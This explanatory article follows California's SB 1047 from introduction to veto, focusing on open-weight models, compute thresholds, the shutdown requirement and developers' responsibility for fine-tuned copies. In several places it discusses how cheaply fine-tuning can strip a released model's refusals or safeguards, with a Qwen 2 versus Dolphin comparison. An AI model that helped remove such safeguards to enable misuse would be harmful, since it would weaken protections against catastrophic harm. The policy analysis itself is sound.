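# Open-weight models and the split among AI safety supporters over California's SB 1047

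## What SB 1047 proposed and why open-weight models were a special case

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in the California Legislature in February 2024. The bill addressed disasters that very large AI models might one day cause, or help people cause, and would have placed duties on the companies that train such models. Both houses passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

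Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Some opponents thought the risk of catastrophe was imaginary. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) quotes Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, which called the bill an exercise in "speculative fiction about imagined threats". Some AI developers publish their models for anyone to download, and people who took the risk seriously disagreed about whether developers could still do this under the bill, and whether they should be able to.

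### Weights, fine-tuning and FLOP

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. The weights start as random values. During training, the developer's computers feed the model text, measure how badly it predicts the next fragment, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Anyone who has the finished weights can run, copy and change the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer may still keep the training data and code private, so the term is looser than "open source", though people in the 2024 debate often used the two interchangeably.

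Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. For example, *AdditiveLLM* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model from Meta with about a billion weights, to predict defects in 3D printing. Researchers can do this kind of work on their own copy of the model, without Meta's help.

Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of single arithmetic operations it takes. *UberWeb* (2026) gives the standard estimate:

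total FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The six comes from roughly two operations per weight per token to run the text through the model, and roughly four more to work out the corrections. For Llama 3.2 1B, with a billion weights and nine trillion training tokens, the formula gives 5.4 × 10^22 operations. Fine-tuning that model on a million tokens, about as much text as several novels, takes 6 × 10^15, which is nine million times fewer. Much of the argument over SB 1047 follows from this gap between the computation needed to make a model and the computation needed to alter one.

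### Serving a model and releasing it

A company that serves a model keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers send in requests. It can log requests, filter both requests and answers, close abusive accounts, retrain the model when someone finds a flaw, or withdraw it. A company that releases the weights has none of these powers over the copies people download. It can publish a corrected version or take down the original, but users can keep running the copies they already have. They can also delete any filter that comes with the download and fine-tune the model to weaken any refusal behavior the developer trained into it.

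A person who fears catastrophe may still want weights published. Outside researchers can study the inside of an open-weight model, run experiments that a company might not allow on its own servers, and repeat each other's work on a model that no one can quietly change in the meantime. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing that June, similarly argues that closed tools escape collective oversight because independent experts cannot examine their workings. It also quotes an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that those companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. Anyone who believes that warning has a reason to want outsiders to examine the companies' products too. Some safety supporters also count concentrated power among the catastrophes to avoid. If a few firms hold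 all the most capable systems, those firms, or a government that takes control of them, gain power over everyone else. Supporters of the bill as well as critics worried about concentration. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Teri Olle of Economic Security California, one of the bill's sponsors, complained that a handful of corporations dominated the AI market.

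The same person may fear release because nobody can undo it. If testers discover, six months after launch, that a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, a company that serves the model can block the behaviour that day, but a company that has released the weights cannot. A developer that publishes weights is therefore relying on its earlier tests to have missed nothing, including whatever people later learn to do with the model. Misuse of open-weight models is also particularly hard to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, an account of an international scientific report of February 2026. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, on the same report, says that open-weight models have significant advantages for research and industry but that their safeguards are easier to remove. Keeping the weights of the most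 advanced models private also helps little if open-weight models soon catch up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in a November update chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

The balance of these considerations depends on what the model can do. Hardly anyone objects to a downloadable model that predicts printing defects, and few safety supporters would defend publishing one that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. SB 1047 dealt with future models whose abilities nobody yet knew, so people with similar fears could disagree about the bill.

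### From introduction to veto

The bill moved quickly and changed often. FastDemocracy's log of legislative actions, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), lists ten amended versions between the introduction and the final votes.

| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee approves it | 9–0 |
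| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee approves it | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee approves it | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| 5 June | Wiener amends it, adding a cost threshold | |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee approves it and strikes the limited duty exemption | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it with major amendments | 11–3 |
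| 28 August | Assembly passes it | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

Senate votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August, even though Wiener had by then narrowed it in several ways. Newsom's main stated objection was that the bill sorted models by size and ignored how people use them.

### Which models the bill covered

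The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that reached the governor, applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models whose training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A large enough fine-tuning run on a covered model also produced a new covered model. From 2027, a state agency could change the FLOP thresholds, but only the Legislature could change the dollar thresholds, apart from an annual adjustment for inflation.

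According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Wiener chose 10^26 because average performance rises predictably with training compute. He argued that the largest models so far had used about 10^25 and that safety tests on them had found warning signs but no dangerous abilities, so he concluded that the next step up was the sensible place to start testing. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used 10^26. A coalition of business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that size is a poor measure of risk, since a small model can be harmful and a large one harmless, and that any such figure would be out of date within a year.

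Early versions tried to deal with the second problem by also covering any model likely to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, whatever its actual compute. The Senate committee's staff found this unclear because nobody had said which benchmarks would be used. On 5 June Wiener replaced the clause with the $100 million condition. This gave developers certainty, but as computing gets cheaper, a run of 10^26 FLOP may cost less than $100 million, and the resulting model would no longer be covered even if it were just as capable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted this and said the Legislature might then have to act again.

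No open-weight model available in mid-2024 reached the threshold, so the bill would not have covered any of them. The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, came closest. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that training it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 38 percent of the threshold. Applying the formula above to the model's weights and the 15 trillion tokens that *AdditiveLLM* reports for Llama 3 gives a similar figure, about 3.6 × 10^25. Assembly staff had written in June that the most advanced models were at about a tenth of the threshold, so the margin was smaller than legislators had been told. A successor with three times the compute would have crossed the FLOP threshold, so the argument was about the next generation of models or the one after.

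### What developers would have had to do

SB 1047 defined a "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them; or something of comparable gravity. It excluded harms that rest on information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harms that the developer's own conduct did not cause or materially enable. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an undated plain-language guide to the August version, predicted that judges would ask the familiar question of whether the attacker could have done the same thing without the developer's model.

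Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, how the tests accounted for later modifications of the model, and when the developer would order a shutdown. Senior staff were responsible for carrying it out. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the full version to the state Attorney General on request.

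A second set of duties applied before release or commercial use. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in negligence law and means the care a sensible person would take in the same position. The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a covered model, or using it beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative of it would cause or materially enable such harm. Yearly outside audits were to begin in 2026, and companies would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

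The Attorney General would have enforced the bill through civil suits. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the cost threshold, those caps would have been $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also have awarded damages and ordered a company to stop what it was doing. Developers would not have needed a licence or official approval to release a model, but they would have had to make their own judgment and be ready to defend it afterwards.

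### The limited duty exemption

For its first four months, the bill exempted developers from most of these duties if they could certify that a covered model lacked "hazardous capabilities", meaning abilities that would make a critical harm significantly easier to bring about. This exemption was first called a "positive safety determination". An April version of the bill, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), renamed it the "limited duty exemption".

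Under the 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer claiming the exemption had to provide "reasonable assurance", which the text distinguished from full or practical certainty, that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The developer could claim the exemption before training by showing that the model would be no more capable overall than one that was plainly harmless or already exempt. Otherwise, it could train the model under the full set of duties, test it, and then claim the exemption. The developer had to certify its claim to a new state office under penalty of perjury. A developer that claimed the exemption before training in good faith but turned out to be wrong stayed within the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other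 requirements.

An exemption was the best option for a company that planned to publish its weights, because it removed the shutdown duty along with the rest. It was also hard to qualify for. The developer's assurance had to allow for later modifications, and a capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. The model therefore had to have little or none of the dangerous knowledge, and training it to refuse dangerous requests was not enough.

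The Chamber of Commerce called the exemption a catch-22, saying developers had to test a model to certify it but could not train it until they had certified it. Senate staff answered that the bill required no such thing. A developer who could not certify in advance could still train under the ordinary duties, and the staff expected most to do so. The bill's text supports the Senate staff's reading. The Assembly privacy committee still struck the exemption in June. Its staff thought it confusing to ask for an assessment of a model that did not yet exist, and saw little sense in exempting some models from a bill whose premise was that all models above a certain size carry risk. Not every safety supporter agreed with the change. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an assessment on the forum LessWrong, argued that it made the bill costlier without making anyone safer. After the change, the developer of a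 large but harmless open-weight model would have had the same formal duties as the developer of a dangerous one, though they should have been much easier to meet.

### Where release met the developer's duties

None of these duties distinguished between serving a model and releasing its weights, but they would have affected the two differently. A developer's tests could take safeguards into account "as appropriate". A company serving a model could therefore count its filters, its monitoring and its power to close accounts, while a company publishing weights could count only safeguards that would still work after someone tried to remove them. The same model could pose an unreasonable risk as a download but not on the company's servers, in which case the bill would have allowed the company to serve the model but not to release its weights.

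SB 1047 would have required companies to report the theft, escape or inadvertent release of a model's weights as a safety incident, but not their deliberate publication, even though publication puts the same weights within reach of the same people. A supporter of the bill could answer that a company publishing on purpose would first have had to assess the risk and find it acceptable, but that answer depends on the quality of the assessment. The requirement that developers be able to shut a model down posed a more obvious problem, since no developer can switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. Legislators rewrote that requirement more than once before the final vote.

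## The shutdown requirement and copies outside the developer's control

Before developers began training a covered model, SB 1047 required them to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of it. Whether a company could still publish the model's weights depended on how the bill defined "full shutdown". The California Legislature's text of 8 April 2024 defined it as stopping the model, and all its copies and derivatives, on all computers and storage devices "within custody, control, or possession of a person". Derivatives included exact copies, modified copies, and the model combined with other software.

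The April text did not specify who this person was. If it was the developer, the company had to be able to stop copies on machines it owned or rented. But the bill defined "person" to include any individual, company, association or other nongovernmental organization, so nearly anyone who might download a model would count. On that reading, the duty extended to every privately held copy, and nobody could have lawfully published a covered model without first qualifying for the exemption.

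The text offers some support for both readings. Nearly every computer is in somebody's possession, so if "a person" meant anyone at all, the words about custody and control excluded almost nothing, and courts usually assume that limiting words have some effect. But a nearby clause on theft referred to weights escaping from "the developer's custody", and the drafters could have written "the developer" in the shutdown clause too. The narrow reading seems better, but a company about to release a very large model would have wanted more certainty.

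### The June rewrites

On 5 June Wiener replaced "a person" with two narrower categories. The amended text counted only copies on computers held by a "nonderivative model developer" (the company that trained the original) or by "a person that operates a computing cluster". It defined a computing cluster as a set of linked machines capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, the smallest such cluster would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform the 10^26 operations at which the bill covered a model. The definition therefore included large data centers but excluded home computers and ordinary office servers.

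Copies of an open-weight model can run in large data centers too, so the amendment excluded some licensed copies from a full shutdown. The exclusion applied if the licensor did not grant the licence at its discretion and the parties did not negotiate it separately. It therefore covered copies under a standard public licence, which anyone can accept by downloading the model, but not copies under a contract with a chosen business partner. If a licence was open to most users but required the largest companies to ask permission, the exclusion would have covered most users' copies but not those of the largest companies.

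The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dropped the licence test at its hearing on 18 June, and its amended version was printed two days later. A full shutdown now meant stopping "any of the following": the training of a covered model, a covered model, and all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer". According to the committee's staff, a developer could now build the shutdown capability into the hardware used to train or run the model rather than the model itself. A company can stop a model on its own servers by ending the job or cutting the power, but neither method stops copies that other people have downloaded and run elsewhere.

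The June wording had two flaws. The third item excluded an exact copy on a stranger's computer, because the copy counted as a derivative that the developer did not control. But the copy also met the definition of a covered model, so the second item, which had no condition about control, still included it. The word "any" could also have weakened the requirement, because a developer could have argued that being able to stop only one of the three was enough. Legislators corrected both flaws in August. The final text, which the California Legislature passed at the end of that month, defined a full shutdown as stopping "all" three and changed the second item to "a covered model controlled by a developer".

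### The "kill switch" objection

Opponents called the requirement a "kill switch". In a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce said developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control, "impeding their ability to open-source their models". The Chamber described the 5 June text fairly. It acknowledged the new licence exclusion but found it hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient". The committee evidently also found the clause hard to follow, since it replaced the wording within two weeks.

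GZERO Media reports that Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains startups, made the point more strongly in a public letter that June, calling the requirement a "de facto ban on open-source AI development". That conclusion follows if "a person" in the April text meant anyone, but it is hard to draw from either June version. GZERO also quotes Steven Tiell of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, who thought the bill "a good start" but objected that it seemed to assume the makers of large models could control the models other people derived from them.

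The best-known version of the objection came from the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024), in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...*, published in Fortune on 6 August. Li wrote that every model over the threshold would have to include a kill switch. She argued that programmers would be less willing to write code and collaborate if they feared that someone might delete the programs they had downloaded and built on. She thought students and academic researchers who work with open-weight models would suffer most. Unlike the Chamber, which had worried that the original developer could not meet its duty, Li worried that the developer or the state might have power over everyone else's copies.

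By then the text had changed again. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists new versions on 20 June and 3 July, and then none until 19 August. Li was therefore writing two months after the committee had limited the clause on derivatives to those a developer controlled. The committee had also answered her point in advance by saying that developers needed to be able to shut down only the models "they themselves control", and that the models people downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". A full shutdown meant stopping a model and did not include deleting it.

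The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same correction in *Dear Fei-Fei*, an open letter to Li, writing that, as he understood the latest version of the bill, the requirement did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before the veto, was more cautious. It accused the bill's opponents of several outright misrepresentations but called this case "more ambiguous". It noted that the bill already contained the limit on derivatives when Li wrote, but also contained the unqualified words "a covered model", which could be read to include a model whose weights were public.

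Brookings' judgment of Li seems right. The bill's author and the committee had plainly tried to rule out what she described, and the better reading of the text did rule it out, but one phrase gave her view some support until August. Brookings is less accurate when it states that earlier versions had "unambiguously" required the developer to have control of the model. The April text, which referred to "a person", did not, so critics who first read the bill in the spring had good reason to be alarmed.

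Some critics were still describing the spring text in August. On 9 August CalChamber (2024), the Chamber's news service, objected that cluster operators would have to predict whether a customer meant to "deploy" a covered model and be able to shut it down "in the event of an emergency". The committee had removed both phrases in June. An unnamed critic in THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), dated 19 August, complained of a control that would halt "the model and all derivative models", and of a performance test based on undefined benchmarks. Wiener had deleted the benchmark test on 5 June. The critic also raised a fair practical question about how a developer could shut down a model that a third party had already downloaded, but by August the bill did not require developers to do this.

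Supporters of the bill also simplified the shutdown requirement. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, wrote in its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) that the requirement applied only to models under a developer's control, "which exempts most open-source models". But the exemption covered only the copies outside the developer's control, so a company that published its weights still had to be able to stop its training run and every copy it ran itself.

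Even after the Legislature passed the bill, the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said in the law school's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* that companies releasing open code cannot track later changes or make sure an "off switch" works, although amendments had reduced the harm to them. He was right about the technology, but the final text did not require an off switch that worked on other people's copies.

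### A model nobody can shut down

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, had the opposite complaint. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, on the 5 June amendments, he agreed with the bill's defenders about what it required. He wrote that he had always understood that developers did not have to shut down copies other people had obtained, and that claiming otherwise after the amendments was "Obvious Nonsense". But he regretted that open-weight developers got an exception because they could not meet the safety need behind the rule, which was to make sure that someone could stop a dangerous model. The exception therefore applied to the models that nobody could stop.

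Mowshowitz saw the same pattern in the incident-reporting requirement, which Wiener narrowed on the same day. A developer had to report safety incidents affecting the original model, or derivatives in its custody, control or possession. If an incident affected somebody else's copy, the developer did not have to tell the state, even though people running other copies might need the warning.

Without this exception, the shutdown duty would have worked as a ban on releasing weights. Unless a developer could get the exemption, it could comply only by keeping the weights private, however harmless the model turned out to be. Once the duty covered only the developer's own copies, the safety of an open release depended almost entirely on the developer's judgment beforehand about whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. People who trusted developers' tests could accept this. Mowshowitz argued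 that if the tests missed something, nobody could stop the model after release, and no later amendment changed that.

### Shutdown during training

Jeremy Howard, who co-wrote an early paper on fine-tuning language models, objected to a different part of the requirement. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) asked why a developer needed shutdown controls before training began. He was writing on 17 June, when the 5 June text was current and the committee was to meet the next day. He argued that if a model's output during training is used only to correct its weights, the model cannot affect anything outside the computer, so there is nothing dangerous to shut down.

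Howard acknowledged an exception. A developer may test a model during training by connecting its inputs and outputs to outside systems. He counted this as deployment, by which he meant running a system that uses the model, whereas release means only handing over the weights and code. He proposed that legislators regulate deployment, including deployment inside the company, but not training or release. A model in training would then need shutdown controls once the developer connected it to outside systems.

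This argument is sound for an unconnected model, but it matters less in practice than it appears. A company can normally interrupt a job on its own machines, so having the shutdown capability from the start adds little burden and avoids disputes over exactly when a test becomes a deployment. Howard's unconnected model also becomes rarer as models spend more of their training using tools or running code. Legislators were not persuaded, and training stayed first on the list in both the June and final texts.

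### One released model under four texts

Suppose a company that does not qualify for an exemption trains a covered model with a trillion weights and publishes the weights under a standard public licence. A stranger downloads a copy and runs it in a commercial data center large enough to count as a computing cluster. The copy proves to be good at breaking into power station control systems, and the stranger starts using it for that.

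| Text | Must the company be able to stop this copy? | Must the data center be able to stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Yes, if "a person" means anyone; no, if it means the developer | Yes, for a very large customer |
| 5 June | No, because of the public licence | No, because the licence exclusion applied here too |
| 20 June | No, though the words "a covered model" left some doubt | Yes, for a very large customer |
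| Final | No | Yes, for a very large customer |

The 5 June text probably excused the data center operator by accident. Wiener put the licence exclusion into the definition of full shutdown, and the operator's duty used the same term, so a clause meant to protect open-weight developers also excused the only party that could have switched the machines off. The committee fixed this by requiring operators to be able to shut down the computing resources themselves.

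Even so, the operator's duties applied only when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model. To reach 10^26 operations, at two operations per weight per token, the stranger would have to process 50 trillion tokens, more than three times the amount of text Meta used to train Llama 3. Anyone renting a few servers would fall far short of that, and anyone using a few machines of their own would have no operator to deal with.

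So in the ordinary case, from 5 June onwards, the bill did not require anyone to be able to stop the copy. The stranger had no duties as a developer either, unless they did a very large fine-tuning run. Under the final text, a run that used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million would have made them the developer of a new covered model, and they would have needed their own shutdown capability. The company could take down the download page and stop the copies it ran itself. It probably did not have to report the incident, since it did not control the copy. The police could pursue the stranger under ordinary criminal law, and the Attorney General could sue the company if it had broken its duties before release, but neither action would stop other people's copies.

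### What the final text still required

A developer of a covered model, open-weight or not, still had to have a working shutdown capability before training began. The capability had to cover the training run, the original model and every derivative under the developer's control, including modified copies it ran for customers. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that the bill did not prescribe how to implement it.

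The bill also did not specify when a developer had to use the shutdown capability. The developer set those conditions in its own safety and security protocol, which the Legislature's final text required it to follow as written. When ordering a shutdown, the developer had to consider whether stopping the model might disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a hospital or electricity grid that relied on it.

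The requirement was also all or nothing, since a full shutdown meant the model stopped running. A July draft of a later federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), lists milder measures alongside shutdown, such as slowing a system down, limiting who can use it or disabling a single capability. These measures also work only if somebody controls the machines the model runs on.

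Cluster operators also still had to be able to shut down any resources that a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer was using enough computing power to train a covered model. An operator that failed to comply risked a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation, according to the California Legislature's final text. The developer had to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled, but its duty to take reasonable care that derivatives did not cause critical harm extended to derivatives outside its control.

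## Responsibility for fine-tuned versions of a released model

SB 1047 required a model's first developer to take care over versions made by other people. Someone who downloaded the model might change its tone in an afternoon, or spend a year and tens of millions of dollars changing it almost beyond recognition. The bill therefore needed a rule for when a version had changed enough to become someone else's responsibility. It originally had none. Wiener added one in June 2024, and legislators then changed it twice.

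### From no limit to a $10 million floor

The April text of SB 1047 treated every copy of a model, modified or not, as a "derivative model" and excluded only models trained entirely independently. Nearly all the bill's duties fell on the developer of the original model. Before release, that developer would have needed reasonable safeguards to stop anyone from using a derivative to cause a critical harm, and would have had to set "reasonable requirements" for people who made derivatives. If a rival company downloaded the model and trained it further with ten times the original compute, the result would still have been a derivative, and the rival would have had few duties of its own.

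On 5 June Wiener amended the bill so that a model stopped counting as a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original. Mowshowitz, who had suggested something similar, called this "The Big Fix". He thought the old wording could have made a company that released weights fully liable for unrelated models that others later trained on top of them. The amendment also required developers to give fine-tuners enough information to work out the original model's compute, since they could not apply the threshold without it.

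The 5 June text made clear when the first developer's responsibility ended, but not who became responsible afterwards. For example, if someone fine-tuned a model of just over 10^26 FLOP with 26 percent of its original compute, the result was no longer a derivative. It was a covered model in its own right only if the original training counted towards its compute total, which the text left unclear. If the original training did not count, nobody was responsible for the new model.

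The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) closed that gap on 18 June by replacing the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much compute became the developer of a new covered model. The earlier text had also exempted derivatives from most duties, so a company could have copied its own model to different machines and called the copy an exempt derivative. The committee removed this loophole by making developers responsible for both covered models and derivatives.

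The dollar condition was added last. In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) still described a limit measured only in FLOP. The California Legislature's enrolled text, which both houses passed in August, set two conditions for fine-tuning to produce a new covered model. The fine-tuning had to use computing power "equal to or greater than three times 10^25" operations, and its cost, as reasonably assessed by the developer, had to exceed $10 million at the average market price of cloud computing when the fine-tuning began.

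Nathan Calvin (2024) explained the change on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He added that a person acquired duties only if they did the whole threshold amount of fine-tuning themselves. Without this rule, someone who downloaded an open-weight model often could not have known how close it already was to the limit, because they could not tell how much fine-tuning it had before release.

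### What the numbers meant

Replacing a percentage with a fixed number made little difference for the smallest covered models and a great deal for larger ones.

| Compute used to train the original | 25 percent rule (5 June) | Fixed rule (18 June) | Fixed rule as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 30% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 3% |
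| 10^28 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^25 | 0.3% |

The two rules set the same limit on fine-tuning compute for an original model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. For smaller models, the fixed rule kept the first developer responsible up to a slightly higher limit, and for larger models the limit was lower than under the percentage rule. The percentage rule would have produced strange results for much larger models. Someone could have fine-tuned a 10^27 FLOP model with twice the compute needed to make a covered model from scratch, and the first developer would still have been responsible for the result.

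Even the fixed amount, 3 × 10^25 FLOP, is far more computation than ordinary fine-tuning uses. By the standard formula of six operations per weight per token, fine-tuning a model with a trillion weights would require five trillion tokens to reach that amount, a third of the text Meta used to train Llama 3.

The dollar condition would have had no effect at 2024 prices. If 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, so any run that met the FLOP condition also met the $10 million one. The dollar condition would have begun to matter only once computing prices fell below a third of that level. In June, Mowshowitz cited rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that 10^26 FLOP cost $70 million, or $110 million on older chips. At those prices, 3 × 10^25 FLOP cost $21 million to $33 million. In August, Mowshowitz predicted in *Guide to SB 1047* that that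 much computing would cost less than $10 million by the start of 2027.

From then on, both thresholds would have been set in dollars. A covered model would have been one that cost at least $100 million to train, and responsibility would have passed to a new developer who spent at least $10 million fine-tuning it. That $10 million would have been 10 percent of the training cost of the cheapest covered model, but 1 percent for a model that cost a billion dollars.

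### How little it takes to change a model

The Assembly committee adopted the 3 × 10^25 threshold while doubting that it made sense. Its staff noted in their analysis that the original developer would have to guarantee a model's safety through fine-tuning of up to nearly a third of the original compute, and added, "It is not clear that this is possible." They cited leaked specifications, which they warned might be unreliable, indicating that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. They also cited OpenAI's statement to customers that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth of the GPT-4 figure.

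Fine-tuning a trillion-weight model on 200,000 tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, which is 25 million times less than the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25. At $100 million per 10^26 FLOP, the computation alone would cost $1.20, though the actual cost would be higher because the fine-tuner needs enough machines to hold the model.

The committee's doubt was reasonable, but "guarantee" overstated the duty. The text it was amending required reasonable assurance and explicitly did not require certainty. Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour without making it dangerous. A hundred examples might teach a model to stop refusing certain questions, but they are unlikely to teach it virology it never learned. The low figure is therefore most worrying for a model that already has dangerous knowledge but refuses to share it.

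Howard had published a real example the day before the hearing. He compared Qwen 2 72B, an open-weight model from China, with Dolphin 2.9.2 Qwen2 72B, a version fine-tuned by others for about 0.03 percent of the original training time. Asked about the detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, Qwen 2 answered that the camps were a lie, while Dolphin answered that the Chinese government had detained an estimated one million or more people. Qwen 2 described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China, and Dolphin described it as a sovereign state whose status is disputed. The bill then shifted responsibility away from the original developers only if fine-tuning reached 25 percent of the original training, about 800 times as much as Dolphin's. Under that rule, Howard wrote, the original developers would be responsible for the new behaviour.

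Qwen 2 was not a covered model, so the bill would not have applied to it or to Dolphin. With 72 billion weights, Qwen 2 would have needed about 230 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, some fifteen times as many as Llama 3. Howard says Dolphin's makers started from the base model, which Qwen's developers had not yet trained for conversation, while the analysis he cites for the censored answers tested the finished "Instruct" version. Comparing Qwen 2 with Dolphin therefore shows how cheaply two groups can give the same base model different opinions, but it is weaker evidence of how cheaply someone can undo finished safeguards, which researchers have tested more directly.

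Still, applying the example's 0.03 percent to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP gives 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or $30,000 at the same prices. Many companies and some individuals could afford that, and they would have stayed far below the threshold.

### Why legislators did not simply lower the threshold

SB 1047 used the same threshold to determine when a fine-tuner took on the duties of a developer and when the original developer stopped being responsible. If legislators had set it at the point where fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour, companies that release weights would have had little to fear from other people's versions, but a student with a rented computer would have had to publish a safety protocol and hire an outside auditor. The actual threshold was high enough that the student had none of a developer's duties and the original developer remained responsible.

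The bill could have relieved both of them of responsibility. Mowshowitz thought this would leave open-weight models with no rules, because a developer could add safeguards that were trivial to undo and disclaim whatever followed. Howard preferred to regulate whoever ran a finished system, counting the compute used to train all the models in it, including merged and fine-tuned ones. An advantage of his approach is that the person running a system can test the version people actually use. However, a small firm running a lightly altered copy of a very large model would then owe the duties the bill meant for the largest AI companies, and a person planning an attack would ignore those duties.

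The committee's answer was the clause that let a state agency revise the FLOP thresholds from 2027. The $10 million floor, which the agency could not change, later made that clause much less useful. At $100 million per 10^26 FLOP, $10 million buys 10^25 FLOP, so lowering the FLOP threshold below that would have made no difference. Even 10^25 FLOP is about eight million times the amount in the committee's example.

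### What the fine-tuner and the original developer each owed

Supporters of the bill often answered worries about fine-tuning by pointing out that small fine-tuners had no duties. Calvin wrote that a person who spent less than $10 million was not a "developer" and had no obligations, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gives the same account. They were right, apart from some whistleblower rules for contractors, and this mattered to the students and small companies that build on open-weight models. But a company deciding whether to publish its weights needed to know what duties it would have for the versions those people made.

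Mowshowitz wrote in his guide that the law did not apply "at all" to anyone below the thresholds, and that original developers remained responsible for cheaper fine-tunes of their models. Much of the public argument was confused because one side was talking about the fine-tuner's duties and the other about the original developer's.

Calvin listed the $10 million floor among the changes that protected the open-source community. It did protect fine-tuners, but it would eventually have made things harder for companies that release weights. Once computing prices fell, a fine-tuning run might use 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost only $9 million. Without the floor, the fine-tuner would have been responsible for the resulting model, whereas the floor was meant to leave that responsibility with the original developer.

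A developer could not have used its licence to make the people who downloaded its model liable for the developer's own failure to take care. The bill's enrolled text voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products, including standard terms that users cannot negotiate. The developer could still have banned dangerous uses in its licence.

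The table is for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP whose weights a company has published, at a computing cost of $100 million per 10^26 FLOP. It follows the apparent intent of the bill's enrolled text.

| What someone else does with the model | Does that person become a developer? | Who had to take care over the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs an exact copy | No | The original developer |
| Fine-tunes it for $30,000 | No | The original developer |
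| Fine-tunes it for $40 million | Yes | Mainly the fine-tuner |
| Is one of five strangers who each add $8 million of fine-tuning in turn | No | Unclear |

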